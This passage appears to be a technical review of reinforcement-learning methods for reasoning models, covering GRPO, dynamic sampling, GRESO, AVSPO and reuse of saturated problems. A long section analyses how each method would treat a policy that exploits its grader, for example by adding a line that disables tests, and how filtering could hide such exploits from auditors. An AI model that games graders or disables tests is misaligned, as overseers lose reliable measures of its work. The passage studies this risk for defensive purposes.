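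He and colleagues also report that AVSPO reduced the ACR from 28–45% to 11–18%, but this reduction is hard to interpret. Rewarding all-correct groups should make them more common, yet the version of AVSPO that acted only on those groups cut their share from 15.2% to 4.2%. The reported share may count groups after AVSPO has added the virtual rewards, which would make the drop largely automatic.

### Reusing problems the policy already solves

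In September 2026, *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) tested what a model can still learn from easy problems. The researchers kept about 4,300 MATH problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, then trained two Qwen3 models on them. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks in maths, reasoning and instruction following:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
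|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers added | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Score from a reward model added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Irrelevant text added to prompts | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Three artificial zero rewards | 30.7 | 35.9 |

The best method replaces two of the eight rollouts with wrong answers. The policy itself generates these when instructed to solve the problem like a student with one plausible misconception. On the smaller model, the gain held across three random seeds, with an average score of 32.0 compared with 29.4 for GRPO.

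The wrong answers have to contain wrong reasoning. When Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer of a correct solution, the scores fell to 27.7 and 33.4, below the untrained models' scores. That version penalises good reasoning along with the altered answer. The full method also helped when only 40% of the training problems were saturated, raising the average score from 38.0 to 39.8.

**Why a larger advantage doesn't necessarily help.** Adding $k$ artificial zeros to a group of $G$ rewards of 1 gives a mean of $G/(G+k)$. Using the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G+k-1$, the variance is

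$$\sigma^2=\frac{Gk}{(G+k)(G+k-1)}$$

The difference between a correct answer's reward and the mean is $k/(G+k)$. Dividing this by $\sigma$ gives the correct answer's advantage:

$$A_+(k)=\sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}}$$

This always increases with $k$, but accuracy did not increase with it on Qwen3-4B:

| Artificial zeros | Advantage of each correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 0 | 38.7 |
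| 1 | 0.33 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.4 |

The zeros give every correct answer the same advantage, so the policy can't learn from them which answers are better. A theorem by He and colleagues helps explain why this can do harm. When every answer in a group passes, a shared positive advantage pushes the policy, on average, toward a higher pass rate. If the pass rate is already 100%, the average push is zero and only sampling noise remains. A larger advantage amplifies this noise, which raises the probability of the answers the policy happened to sample at the expense of others that are just as good.

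Raising the temperature had mixed results. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports more success with setting the temperature for each prompt according to that prompt's history.

### What happens if the unanimous reward comes from an exploit?

Consider a batch of 100 prompts with eight rollouts each. On 40 prompts, all eight answers pass by exploiting the grader. On 10, all eight are correct, and on another 10, all eight fail. On the remaining 40, half the answers pass, all of them correctly. Discarding the unanimous groups changes the statistics as follows:

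| Statistic | All 100 groups | The 40 mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Unanimous groups | 60% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 30% | 50% |
| Exploits among accepted answers | 57% | 0% |

**Dynamic sampling** would need about 250 prompts to find 100 mixed groups. At the same rates, it would generate and discard about 100 exploited groups, containing 800 exploiting answers. An engineer who audited only the answers used in the update would find no exploits, and any statistic computed after filtering would look healthy.

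Like plain GRPO, dynamic sampling doesn't reinforce the exploit on those prompts, but it doesn't make the policy unlearn it either. A rare exploit that passes where the other answers fail also makes its group mixed, so the filter keeps it. Because dynamic sampling searches more prompts for each update, it has more chances to find such an exploit. (Some evidence that more rollouts per prompt bring exploits earlier comes from a different change, so it doesn't test this.)

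**GRESO** hides the exploited prompts earlier, by not sampling them. If all 40 had been unanimous three times in a row and $p_e$ were 0.3, only about one would appear in each pass through the data, so even the unfiltered rollouts would contain few exploits. But GRESO's records could help an engineer find the exploited prompts, because a fully exploited prompt would have a long run of unanimous success.

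Old records can also delay the effect of a repair. If the engineer fixes the grader during the run, GRESO still skips each of these prompts 97.3% of the time until it samples the prompt again, which would take 37 passes on average at a fixed $p_e$. A prompt that *ReNCE* has removed would never return unless the engineer restored it.

**Methods that reward unanimous success** can't tell the 40 exploited prompts from the 10 that the policy solves correctly, so four-fifths of the groups they reward contain exploits. The strength of that reward differs (the last two rows use the sample standard deviation, as in the derivation above):

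| Method | Advantage of an exploiting answer |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 |
| RL-ZVP | 0.1 times the entropy at each token |
| AVSPO | 0.77 |
| Three artificial zeros | 0.58 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers | 0.54, with −1.62 for each wrong answer |

RL-ZVP would barely reinforce a predictable stock phrase. At an entropy of 0.05 nats per token, the advantage is only 0.005. If the exploit is a varied program followed by a fixed line that disables the tests, RL-ZVP would mostly reinforce the program rather than that line.

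AVSPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but its added push toward the exploit can still be modest. In a simple model where the policy either exploits the grader or fails, seven virtual rewards increase the average push toward the exploit by about 22% compared with GRPO when the exploit rate is 95%. At a 100% exploit rate, the average push is zero and only noise remains. Because the policy uses the same weights for all prompts, the effect could also spread to prompts where the exploit is still uncommon.

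Deliberately wrong answers could be worse. If they receive a reward of 0, the update favours six exploits over two genuine but mistaken attempts, which trains the policy to stop attempting the problem. A separate reward model might score the least blatant exploit highest, but it can't favour a correct answer that the group doesn't contain.

None of the papers that introduced dynamic sampling, GRESO, RL-ZVP, AVSPO or the reuse of saturated problems tested its method with a grader that the policy had learned to fool. The evidence for each consequence is therefore uneven:

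| Consequence | Basis |
|---|---|
| Skipping prompts makes unanimous groups look rarer | Tested: late in training, over 70% of sampled groups were mixed with GRESO, and about 20% with dynamic sampling |
| Filtering removes fully exploited groups from the update and from later statistics | Follows directly from the filtering rule |
| Rewarding all-passing groups raises the pass rate on average, whether or not the answers are correct | He and colleagues' theorem, for updates without clipping |
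| RL-ZVP reinforces a stock phrase less than AVSPO does | Follows from the formulas, but not tested |
| Added rewards spread an exploit to other prompts | Plausible because prompts share weights, but not tested |
| Deliberately wrong answers discourage genuine attempts | Follows from the advantages if the wrong answers receive 0, but not tested |
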